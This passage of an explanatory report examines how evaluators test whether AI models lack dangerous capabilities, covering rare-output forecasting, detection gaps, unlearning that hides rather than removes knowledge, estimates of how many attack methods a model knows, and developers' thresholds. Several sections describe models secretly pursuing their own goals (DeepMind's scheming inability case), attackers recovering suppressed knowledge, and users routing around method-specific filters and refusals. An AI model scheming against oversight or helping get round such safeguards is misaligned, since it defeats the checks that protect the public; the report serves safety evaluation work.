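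*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies this variation between requests by estimating the probability pᵢ that each request will produce the unwanted output. If users make n requests, the chance of at least one such output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Much of this risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, which a small test is likely to miss.

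A request that has never produced a dangerous output may still have a small chance of doing so, and a test without any successes can be used to estimate that chance. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities among the requests rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows. They transformed the ten highest probabilities from a small test, fitted a line to them, and extended the line to a larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of their misuse cases.

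Forecasting improves on reporting zero successes, but it doesn't prove that a model can't do something. The forecasts depend on later requests coming from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues studied simulated attackers who didn't adapt to the model's answers, but a determined person would change her approach when it failed.

### Gaps in the tests

More attempts won't help if the tests miss a whole range of capabilities. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this by placing capabilities on a single scale from less to more dangerous. The AI model being tested has a true level that the evaluators can't see, so they estimate it as the highest level at which any test detects a capability.

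The tests have a detection rate r(u) at each level u, which is high where testing is thorough and zero where there is none. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level x is

F(x) = exp(−∫ₓʸ r(u) du).

The integral adds up the detection rates between x and the true level. If the total is large, testing would almost certainly have found something above x, and if it is zero, testing can't have found anything there.

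In Bova and colleagues' example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and developers set a danger threshold at 5. Once a model has reached level 10, the chance that the tests missed it crossing the threshold depends on how well they cover levels 5 to 10. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their reported results.

| Coverage between levels 5 and 10 | Strong tests (rate 2) | Weak tests (rate 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
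| The same rate throughout | Under 0.1% missed | 8% missed |
| The rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% missed | 41% missed |

Without coverage of the upper levels, the weak tests are about five times as likely to miss the crossing. The strong tests are affected less because they have a good chance of detecting something between 5 and 6.

A gap also makes the estimate too low. Suppose the tests have a detection rate of 2 up to level 5 and nobody tests above that. If the model's true level is 8, the estimate can't exceed 5 and will average about 4.5, an error of 3.5. If the model improves to level 9, the estimate stays the same and the error grows to 4.5. Anyone reading the results would conclude that the model had stopped improving. (Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but their own formula subtracts the true level from the estimate, which makes it negative.)

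The numbers are illustrations, and the model simplifies a good deal. Dangerous capabilities don't all fall on a single scale. Among the five methods for T, for example, an AI might know E without knowing C. The model also assumes that tests never produce false positives. If they did, taking the highest result would be risky, because one grading error at the top of the scale would set the whole estimate.

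How strongly a failed test suggests that a model lacks a capability depends on the test's detection rate, which is how often it reveals the capability in models that have it. Suppose evaluators think beforehand that a model is equally likely to have a capability or lack it, and that a model without it always fails. If a capable model would fail 41 per cent of the time, a failure raises the probability that the model lacks the capability from 50 to about 71 per cent. If a capable model would fail only 9 per cent of the time, the probability rises to about 92 per cent. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a report gives only the model's failure.

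Evaluators could estimate how often their tests miss a skill by running them on models known to have a comparable but harmless one. For example, they might teach a model an invented recipe and count how often their usual methods fail to bring it out. Research on removing knowledge from models suggests caution about this approach.

### Removed knowledge

Developers can try to make an inability claim true by removing dangerous knowledge from a model, which is called unlearning. Afterwards, the model fails questions it used to answer. This tests the inability argument unusually directly, because researchers know the model had the knowledge and can examine whether its failures show that the knowledge is gone.

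Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal exactly in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Suppose a model is meant to unlearn whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has fully removed the answer, 1948, the resulting weights should be no different, except by chance, from what they would have been if the true answer had been 1949. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model that still knows the date but has learned to give a wrong one does not meet this definition.

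"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tests for removal using facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when an unrelated one did. The paper applies unlearning to all the facts, then gives a simulated attacker four fifths of them and measures how well the attacker can get the model to answer questions about the rest. If the attacker succeeds, the information about the remaining facts must have come from the model.

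For information that the model had learned in its main training, the attacker recovered at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy against every unlearning method tested that had left the model's other abilities largely intact. These methods had hidden most of the information rather than removing it. An evaluator who had only asked the questions directly would have recorded mostly failures and might have concluded that the model didn't know the answers.

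The 88 per cent is a share of the original model's accuracy, which includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60 per cent on questions with four options, 88 per cent of that would be about 53. Since guessing alone scores 25, the attacker would have recovered about 79 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing, which is still far too much to support a claim that the model lacks the ability.

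Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that tests like these can overestimate or underestimate what a model knows. A test may teach the model the knowledge it is meant to detect. They used questions about invented writers and a model released before the questions were written, so it couldn't have known the answers. Training the model on questions about some of the writers improved its answers about others. The questions apparently shared patterns that helped the model guess, even though the writers were unrelated. In an unlearning test, the same improvement would have looked like hidden knowledge.

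Results can also depend on the form of the question. One technique restored nearly all of an unlearned model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions but helped little when the model had to write out the answer. Someone who wants to carry out a method needs the written answer, so a multiple-choice result could make the remaining danger look greater than it is. Other techniques might still bring out the written answer.

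This criticism is a good reason to check each result, but it doesn't overturn Deeb and Roger's. They chose independent facts to avoid teaching the model the answers, and they state that the attacker's facts must not help a model guess the others if it never knew them. Feng and colleagues show that collections of facts can fail this requirement even when they seem independent. Researchers can check for this by running the same test on a model that never had the knowledge. If only the unlearned model improves, the knowledge was probably still there, but if both improve equally, the test is teaching the answers.

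Even in a well-designed study, a successful attack proves more than a failed one. If an attacker recovers a fact that the model couldn't have guessed or learned from the test, unlearning has failed for that fact, but if the attacker recovers nothing, a better attacker might still succeed. Deeb and Roger add that unlearning may look more effective for facts that researchers taught the model in additional training than for those it learned originally. Testing evaluators on an invented recipe has the same problem, because a planted skill may be easier or harder to bring out than one the model picked up by itself.

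### What has become of inability arguments

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers relied largely on inability arguments, stated or implied, for the systems available at the time. They named completeness as perhaps the core challenge, because it is hard to know whether one has listed every risk and run enough tests. Later work has not solved this problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

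In 2025, Google DeepMind published a detailed inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that a model would need both enough awareness of its situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause such harm, and used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's argument that Gemini lacked the abilities needed for scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports their judgment that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini failed to show these abilities reliably on DeepMind's tasks. They judged that the tests gave only weak support to the stronger claim of inability, that Gemini lacked the abilities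 that would matter in actual use.

The reviewers also criticized DeepMind's threat model. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the company more than $460 million. This required no stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the usual controls. If an AI model could do severe damage in the same way, a test showing that it lacks stealth would not rule out that damage. Accidents are imperfect evidence about deliberate sabotage, but this example shows that DeepMind needed to defend its list of requirements as carefully as its test results.

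*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) rebuilds DeepMind's case around control, meaning safeguards that should prevent harm even if the model is capable of it. It notes that many of the remaining defeaters "would be fatal for an inability argument alone", and sees a strong case for dropping the inability branch. This makes sense for a model that a company runs on its own computers. But users can remove many of the safeguards from a model with public weights, so developers have to rely more on inability to claim that such a model is safe.

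Model reports have changed too. In November 2025 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.5 did not cross two of its capability thresholds, but *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about the report, notes that a qualification followed immediately. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on a later report, says that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on judging the overall risk. The same notes say that Claude Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's tests that the tests could no longer measure its limits. A developer can't use test scores to argue that a model lacks a capability when those scores are above the threshold.

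Anthropic often assesses the risks of its less capable models by comparing them with its most capable one. In May 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance "the capability frontier beyond our most capable model", and in June it made a similar judgment about Claude Sonnet 5. The reasoning is that if the company has already accepted the risks of a stronger model, a weaker one shouldn't add much risk.

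Comparing a model with a stronger one avoids some of the difficulty of proving inability. If the evaluators' elicitation falls short by a similar amount for both models, the comparison may still be fair even though both scores are too low. But the conclusion depends on the earlier judgment about the stronger model, and it doesn't show that the weaker model lacks a capability. Anthropic made that separate claim about Claude Opus 5 in July, when it wrote that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It described the model's research abilities as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5 but said that it was "not close to substituting for" the company's own researchers and engineers.

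A comparison of overall capability can also miss differences in which methods each model knows. Suppose a stronger model knows methods A, B and C for a task, and a weaker one knows only B and E. The weaker model would probably score lower on most tests. But if the developer had prepared its safeguards only for the stronger model's methods, they would not have been designed for E, and nobody would learn about E from a statement that the weaker model does not advance the frontier.

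## Estimating how many methods a model knows

To say that a model knows "most of the methods" for task T, evaluators need to know how many methods it knows and how many there are. Both numbers depend on when two procedures count as the same method, so evaluators have to settle that first.

### One method or two?

Suppose a parent keeps the biscuits in a high cupboard, and a child can get at them in four ways.

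| Way | Steps | Materials | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Drag it over, climb, reach | A chair | A lock on the cupboard |
| Stool | Drag it over, climb, reach | A stool | A lock on the cupboard |
| Broom | Knock the packet off the shelf | A broom | A lock on the cupboard |
| Grandmother, who would have a key | Ask her | None | A word with grandmother |
| Number of methods | 3 | 4 | 2 |

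The parent counts two methods because she has two things to do. A babysitter who can only carry things out of the kitchen would count by materials, because taking away the chair still leaves the stool. Someone who wants to know how much the child has learned would count by steps, since a child who can climb on a chair can also climb on a stool.

An engineer choosing what to block would count the methods for a dangerous task by safeguard, and an official who monitors purchases would count them by materials. An evaluator interested in how much the model knows might count them by steps. All three could count the same answers correctly and get different totals.

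Counting by safeguard makes the total change whenever the defenses do, which is a problem even when the aim is to prevent harm. If the parent can't fit a lock and clears away the furniture instead, the broom becomes a separate method, and her total rises from two to three although the child has learned nothing. Graders should therefore describe each procedure in detail and merge procedures only once they know which decision the count is for. A record that contains only "method B" can't be split later.

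### Estimating what has not appeared yet

Evaluators who have collected a few hundred answers from a model need to estimate how many new methods more answers would reveal. The naturalist Alexander Corbet faced much the same problem in the early 1940s. He had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new, while they were breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Let n be the number of answers and f₁ the number of methods that appear exactly once among them. The estimated chance that the next answer contains a new method is

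f₁ / n.

To see why, suppose we shuffle the n answers and turn them over one at a time. The last answer is new only if its method appears in no other answer. Each answer is equally likely to come last, and f₁ of them contain a method that appears only once, so the chance that the last answer is new is f₁/n. The chance that the next answer is new should be about the same.

Suppose we ask a cook for a pasta recipe 100 times. She gives 20 different recipes, six of them once and three of them twice. The estimated chance that her next answer will be a new recipe is 6 per cent.

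That doesn't tell us how many recipes she knows. For this, ecologists often use the Chao1 estimate, which adds a guess at the number of unseen species to the number seen:

Chao1 = S + f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of species seen and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. The cook's total would be 20 + 36/6, or 26 recipes.

Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) show how to derive this formula in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*. Suppose each recipe turns up λ times on average, following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. Then the number of recipes seen once (f₁) divided by the number never seen (f₀) should be about λ, and the number seen twice (f₂) divided by f₁ should be about λ/2. So f₁/f₀ is about twice f₂/f₁, which gives f₀ ≈ f₁²/(2f₂).

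The formula fails when f₂ is zero, so statisticians also use a bias-corrected version:

S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)).

This gives the cook about 24 recipes.

In practice, some recipes come up much more often than others, and the rarest are the most likely to be missed. Chao1 is therefore better understood as a lower bound for large samples than as a best guess. In Schmitz and Rahmann's tests on simulated populations, its estimates were often far too low when the sample was small and many species were rare.

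Counting errors can push the estimate up instead. If a grader mistakes a rewording of a familiar recipe for a new one, she wrongly counts it as a method seen once. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses f₁/n to measure how much of a model's range of outputs a sample has covered, warns that failing to merge paraphrases inflates the figure.

### How many theorems does a model know?

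In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of estimate to nine language models released between 2023 and early 2025. In their main experiment, they asked each model 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems. They discarded names they couldn't find in Wikipedia or two mathematical databases, and merged names that led to the same web page. Then they counted how often each theorem appeared and estimated how many more the model would list if they kept asking.

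They wanted to look much further ahead than the next answer. If t is the number of further answers divided by the number already collected, a classic formula predicts that the new answers will contain

t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

new theorems. This works well when t is at most 1, but Li and colleagues set t to 100. The second term is then 10,000 times f₂, so a small accident in the counts can change the prediction by thousands. They therefore used a smoothed version, which keeps only the first k terms and shrinks each of them:

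Unseen = Σ hₛfₛ, for s from 1 to k, with hₛ = −(−t)ˢ · P(X ≥ s).

Here X is the number of successes in k trials that each succeed with probability 1/(t + 1). With t = 100 and k = 8, each theorem seen once adds about 7.7 to the estimate, each one seen twice subtracts about 26, and each one seen three times adds about 52.

The results for six of the models were as follows.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
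|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-V3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| LLaMA-V3-3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo listed more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4o has the higher estimated total because a larger share of the theorems it listed were rare. Li and colleagues find this reassuring, since ChatGPT-4o had more training data. They also report that models typically express only 20 to 50 per cent of their estimated knowledge, but seven of the nine models listed more than half of their estimated total of theorems. Across all the tasks in the study, which also covered diseases, document searches and open-ended questions, the share ranged from 10 to 100 per cent.

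These totals are unlikely to measure knowledge. The table's estimate for LLaMA-V3-3B, a small model, is more than six times its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far more capable one, probably because Claude kept listing the same famous theorems. Both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total also tended to fall when the researchers removed instructions such as the one to aim for variety and include rare theorems, even though the models hadn't changed.

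The long extrapolation is another reason for doubt. Li and colleagues tested their method by hiding part of the data and predicting its contents. The predictions were close, but the tests went only as far as t = 3. Schmitz and Rahmann found that smoothed estimators like this one strongly overestimated the total when the sample was a small percentage of the population. At t = 100, the sample is about 1 per cent of the population.

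Theorems are also unusually easy to count, because each has a name and often its own web page. Li and colleagues point out that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it, and that their approach would be much harder to apply to proof techniques, since one proof may combine several. Methods for a dangerous task are more like proof techniques. Graders would have to check that each answer is a complete method and decide whether it is new.

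### Applying the estimates to task T

The model gave 171 complete answers on task T, 170 with method B and one with method A. So n is 171, f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0. The estimated chance that the next complete answer contains a new method is 1/171, or about 0.6 per cent. The bias-corrected Chao1 estimate is 2 + (1 × 0)/(2 × 1), which is 2. On these figures, the evaluators seem to have found every method the model knows, although specialists know five methods.

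The figure of 0.6 per cent is less certain than it looks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee from McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any distribution of answers. With 95 per cent confidence, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/n)

of the true chance. For 171 answers, this comes to about 39 percentage points. The guarantee allows for the worst case, so the actual error is probably much smaller, but evaluators would need about 10,000 answers to guarantee an error of at most 5 points.

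The Chao1 estimate is also fragile. If the specialists passed the single account of A by mistake, the estimate falls to 1. If one more answer had contained C, three methods would have appeared, two of them once, and the estimate would have been 4. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that common species provide almost no information about how many rare ones are missing, so the 170 accounts of B do little to make the estimate more reliable.

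The counting rule can make an even bigger difference. Suppose the accounts of B differ in their materials, so a strict grader could split them into three common variants and four that appear once each.

| How graders count the same 171 answers | Methods seen | Seen once | Chance that the next is new | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By safeguard, if one safeguard stops both A and B | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
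| As the specialists do | 2 | 1 | 0.6% | 2 |
| By materials | 8 | 5 | 2.9% | 18 |

A report that gave any of these totals without the counting rule would be nearly useless.

Suppose the evaluators then make 50 more requests, asking for a method other than B and D, and the model gives C in full in 12 of them. C never appeared in the first 200 attempts, but it appears in 24 per cent of attempts with the new request.

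This doesn't refute the estimate of 0.6 per cent, which was about the next complete answer to the original request. An ecologist who traps insects only by day can estimate the number of day-flying species quite well, but her estimate won't include night-flying moths, however many days she traps. Similarly, the original request brought out the model's usual method, so the estimate measured what that request brings out rather than what the model knows.

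Putting all 250 attempts into the formula wouldn't fix this either. The formula would give a total of three methods, but it assumes that every answer comes from the same source, and these answers came from two different requests. The evaluators can safely say that the model has now given A, B and C in full at least once.

### Ways to look for more methods

The easiest test of breadth is to ask the model to list every method it knows. The list may be too short because the model stops at a conventional length, or too long because it includes methods that don't work. In the theorem study, asking for 20 theorems at a time tended to bring out more than asking for 10. A list also usually gives each method only a line or two, which may show that the model can name a method but not that it can describe it in full. Evaluators should therefore ask for the full method behind each entry and have specialists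 check it. Asking the model how many methods it knows is no substitute, since Li and colleagues note that answers to such questions are often inconsistent or exaggerated.

If specialists have already listed the methods, evaluators can make better use of their attempts by asking for each method by name. Suppose they replace the original 200 attempts with 40 requests for each of T's five methods. If the model gives a method in one out of ten requests for it, they have a 98.5 per cent chance of seeing that method at least once.

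But naming the method in the request may give away part of the answer. The question "How do I bake bread in a flowerpot?" already contains the idea of using a flowerpot, which might never occur to a novice. So success on such a request shows what the model can give someone who has already heard of the method. If the model consistently fails even with this hint, that is better evidence that it doesn't know the method than if it merely never brings the method up.

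Requests that exclude earlier answers, like the 50 requests about T, are a good test of what an ordinary user could get by persisting, because someone who has seen B needs no specialist knowledge to ask for something else. The evaluators can exclude C next and continue until nothing new appears. However, the model may present a variant of B as new, or answer that there are no other methods when it could state one if asked for it by name. The evaluators therefore can't tell from the 50 requests whether the model knows E.

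#### Letting a model design the tests

In the three designs so far, people write the requests. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) gave this job to a language model. This model, the "scientist", sees a sample of earlier tasks, then proposes a new type of task and writes code to test it. It discards the proposal if it is too similar to earlier ones. Another model, the "subject", attempts the remaining tasks, and a program or a model acting as judge scores the results.

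With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, including some that GPT-4o failed. About 20 per cent of the proposals were still new at the end, so the search was far from complete. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist and GPT-4o still as the subject, the search produced 2,873 tasks, many of them more unusual. So the number of tasks found depends on which model does the searching, just as the number of methods found for T depended on the request.

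Lu and colleagues were looking for different tasks, but evaluators could adapt the idea to look for different methods for the same task. The scientist would propose approaches to T, and the subject would try to turn each one into a complete method. This could find methods that no specialist has listed. The judge would be a weak point, though. Human reviewers of the GPT-4o results mostly agreed with the automatic scores, but less so on very difficult tasks, and the judge was slightly too generous. Lu and colleagues recommend using their system to supplement existing safety tests. They used models from 2024, and newer ones might search and judge better.

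#### Methods that nobody has listed

Even a good search won't help if graders fail to recognize a new method. The specialists decided that four of the model's 200 answers on T wouldn't work. If they did so by comparing the answers with their own list, they may have rejected a sixth working method. In a simulated network, a program would catch this mistake by running the attack. For many other dangerous tasks, testing the method would be unacceptable, so specialists have to judge it from a description.

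Evaluators can get some idea of what a list is missing by having two panels compile lists separately. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and then counting the marked ones in a second catch. If one panel lists *a* methods, the other lists *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *ab/m*. Suppose each panel lists four methods for T and three appear on both lists. The estimate is 16/3, or about 5.3, which is close to the five methods that appear on at least one list. But specialists who trained on the same textbooks tend to overlook the same methods, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

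A complete list would also be dangerous, because it would save an attacker the work of finding and comparing methods. Evaluators can limit the risk by giving each specialist only one method to grade and identifying methods by letter in shared records. This makes it harder to notice when two specialists are grading the same method under different letters, so at least one trusted person probably has to see everything. Evaluators don't need a list at the start if they exclude earlier answers or use automated discovery, but the transcripts gradually become one. They should therefore decide before testing whether they need to know the full breadth of the model's knowledge.

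### From the tested items to a whole domain

Claims about breadth often go beyond a single task, as when a report says that a model can troubleshoot virology experiments and the evidence is a set of questions. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, AI 800-3), which distinguishes two things that a score on such questions can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions that could have been in the test.

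The two estimates may be the same number but differ in certainty. Suppose evaluators ask a model 40 questions, ten times each, and it gets the same 30 right every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 75 per cent, with almost no uncertainty. But another 40 questions might have been easier or harder for it. If the evaluators drew the 40 at random from a much larger pool, a 95 per cent interval for its accuracy on the whole pool would run from about 62 to 88 per cent. Asking the same questions another hundred times wouldn't narrow that interval, because the repeats wouldn't show how the model does on other questions.

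Lu and colleagues had no fixed pool of questions to generalize to, but most benchmarks imply one. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024) observes that people use benchmarks to find out how well a model would do on similar tasks, yet often measure only its average score on the test itself. Keller and colleagues analyzed results from 22 models on three benchmarks, using a statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, which announces this work, includes a comparison that shows why this separation is useful. A set of models averaged about 83 per cent both on word problems about tables and on questions about whether arguments are valid, but on the table problems they were more consistent on each question and varied more from question to question.

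An average over methods can hide the same difference. A model that always gives four of T's five methods when asked for them by name, and never gives the fifth, scores 80 per cent. So does a model that gives each of the five in 80 per cent of attempts. An engineer could leave out the safeguard against the fifth method for the first model, at least if the list is complete, but would need all five safeguards for the second.

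NIST asks evaluators to define explicitly which accuracy they are reporting. For a claim about a whole domain, they also need to say which questions belong to it, how they chose the ones they used, and how much the results varied between questions. The interval in the example above is valid only if the questions were chosen at random. If specialists had written the 40 questions about the problems they knew best, the interval would not apply to the problems they left out.

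Lists of methods nearly always have this problem, because specialists can list only the methods they have heard of. After the extra requests, evaluators could report that the model had given three of the five listed methods for T in full at least once. They couldn't conclude that it knows 60 per cent of all the ways to do T, because the five aren't a random sample of those ways.

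## When one known method is enough for a decision

Someone who wants to do task T doesn't need 60 per cent of the methods, or even two of them. This suggests a short argument that breadth makes no difference to how dangerous a model is:

1. A person who wants to do T needs only one method that works.
2. The model supplies one.
3. So the model is dangerous, whatever else it knows.

If this is right, evaluators can stop testing as soon as specialists approve the first account of method B. Stopping there is often sensible when deciding whether to worry about a model at all. But a correct method may be of little use to the people in the threat model, and some later decisions depend on the other methods.

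### What the one method has to achieve

Method B might be in every textbook on the subject, in which case a model's account of it may add nothing for someone who owns the textbook and can follow it. CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate, and a person's skills and resources to a ladder that she climbs to reach it. Even a novice starts with a few rungs, and a state laboratory starts with many. A model adds to the danger by supplying rungs that the person lacks.

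A method may also need something she can't buy, which would make even complete instructions little use to her. But this objection is only as strong as the controls on sales. The US government has a framework for screening orders of synthetic genetic material, but CSIS notes that an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later.

Some methods work but are easy to catch. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) considers software developers who attack the critical infrastructure they work for. If basic security software would stop a model's malicious code in time, the code would probably do no damage on a monitored network. The paper therefore suggests a threshold that the model reaches only if standard security tools would probably miss its code.

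Finally, the method may cause less harm than the threat model assumes. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes chemical attack plans that were plausible on paper but had problems of scale that the model couldn't solve. Such a plan could still hurt people, but Anthropic's thresholds concern catastrophic damage.

With these conditions added, the argument needs a method m for which all of the following are true:

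∃m (S(m) ∧ N(m) ∧ F(m) ∧ U(m) ∧ H(m))

S(m) means that the model supplies method m, and N(m) means that the person couldn't easily have found m elsewhere. F(m) means that she can get what m requires and carry it out, U(m) means that nobody would stop her first, and H(m) means that m would cause the harm in question. The same method has to meet all five conditions. Suppose the three methods the model has given for T compare as follows.

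| Condition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to find without the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Possible with what the person can get | No | Yes | Yes |
| Likely to go unnoticed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Causes the harm in the threat model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At least two methods meet each condition, but no method meets all four. A model that knew only one method could be more dangerous than this one if that method met all four conditions.

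Evaluators will rarely be able to fill in such a table with confidence. When they can't, the number of methods the model knows matters even for deciding whether to worry. If each method has an independent 30 per cent chance of meeting every condition, a model that knows one method has a 30 per cent chance of supplying at least one dangerous method. With three methods the chance is 66 per cent, and with five it is 83 per cent. Evaluators can therefore ignore what else the model knows only when they are sure that the method they have seen meets every condition.

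### Help with choosing and repairing a method

A model can do more than repeat textbooks, which is the best reply to the objection about them. A beginner with forty bread recipes may not know which one suits her oven, or what to do when the dough stays flat. CSIS accepts that help of this kind can be dangerous. It counts a large increase in speed, scale, reliability or concealment, even if the person could already have reached the outcome.

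Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 give the reply some support. Specialists found the model good at choosing among candidates when it had to balance several properties, and at correcting known points of failure in standard procedures. It also helped with planning that a scientist might overlook. Such help could change the entries in the table above, for instance by letting the person use a method that was beyond her skills.

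In the same tests, five teams of three used the model to write complete plans for a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. The model often identified scientific flaws in a request but carried it out anyway, and it recovered poorly when reviewers pointed out its errors. It seems to have been better at fixing failures that specialists already understood than at dealing with new ones. Users with more expertise also benefited more from it, so the reply is stronger for a trained person than for a novice. Anthropic couldn't test whether the designs would work, so all of this evidence concerns written plans.

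A narrower version of the argument therefore holds. If one method meets the conditions when we count the model's help with choosing and repairing it, that is enough reason to add safeguards, but designing them requires more information.

### Blocking every branch

Gekker and colleagues observe that most threat models require several capabilities together, or at least include several paths to harm. Engineers can draw both features as a tree. In this invented version for task T, each branch is a method, and a method works only if the person completes every step.

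```
Someone succeeds at T if any one of these works
├── A: step 1 and step 2
├── B: step 1 and step 3
├── C: step 1 and step 4
├── D: step 3 and step 5
└── E: step 6
```

A defender can stop a method by blocking one of its steps, but to stop T she has to block a step on every branch. An engineer who knows only B could block step 1 or step 3, and has no reason to prefer either. If she knows the whole tree, she can see that blocking step 1 also stops A and C. She can then stop T with three safeguards, on step 1, step 6 and either step in D. Knowing more methods can thus make the defense more efficient as well as more complete.

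Suppose she gives each of the five methods its own safeguard, each safeguard has a 90 per cent chance of holding against a particular attacker, and failures are independent. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. To reach 90 per cent overall, each would need about a 97.9 per cent chance of holding. If three safeguards of the original quality could cover the whole tree, the chance that all of them hold would be higher than with five, at about 73 per cent.

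If the failures aren't independent, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. The risk also depends on whether 90 per cent is the chance of stopping a person for good or of stopping one attempt. If it is per attempt, and attempts are independent, someone who tries a single method ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of getting through.

An incomplete list is most likely to cause trouble when it is used to filter a model's answers. When evaluators asked the model for something other than B and D, it gave them C in 12 of 50 requests. A user blocked by a filter on B and D will probably make the same request. At the same rate, she would have about a 75 per cent chance of seeing C within five tries.

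One solution is to filter by topic instead of by method. The extra filters on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, respond to topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so they can stop a method that nobody has listed, but they also stop a lot of legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August to reduce false positives. The company continued to block work that could be used for good or harm, in fields such as virology and toxicology.

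A refusal rate, like an average score, can hide an open branch. In tests that tried to get around the models' refusals, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement. But if the tests had covered five methods equally, a model could have scored 91.5 per cent by refusing every request about four of them and only 57.5 per cent of requests about the fifth. (OpenAI has other layers of protection behind the refusals.)

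Breadth matters for the same reason in monitoring and in judging whether unlearning has worked. A supplier who watches for purchases typical of B may not notice someone following E. Even if a developer shows that a model no longer knows B, the model may still know another way to do T.

A claim that a model is safe after such measures covers every branch, including any that the specialists left out. The defender can ignore a branch only while it fails one of the earlier conditions. If a method is harmless because its materials are hard to buy, a change in the rules for suppliers could make it dangerous even if the model stays the same.

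### What developers' thresholds count

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and well-resourced teams. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose absence is currently the main barrier, so that a team could get from design to deployment without recruiting any of them.

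A model can meet each of OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds in either of two ways. OpenAI rates a model High if it can develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, or if it can meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. It rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

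These thresholds differ in whether one method is enough, whose success counts, and what the developer does when the evidence is unclear.

| Threshold | For which user | Is one method enough? | What happens in case of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Someone with a basic technical background | Apparently, if the help covers making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Anthropic treats the model as having the capability |
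| Anthropic's CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Unclear; it depends on which experts the model can replace | Anthropic weighs the evidence, and has left a borderline model below |
| OpenAI's High (cyber) | Unspecified | Apparently, under either condition | OpenAI plans as though each new model could reach it |
| OpenAI's Critical (cyber) | Nobody, or someone who only states a goal | Only if it works on many systems, under the first condition; perhaps, under the second | OpenAI tightens its own security before deciding |

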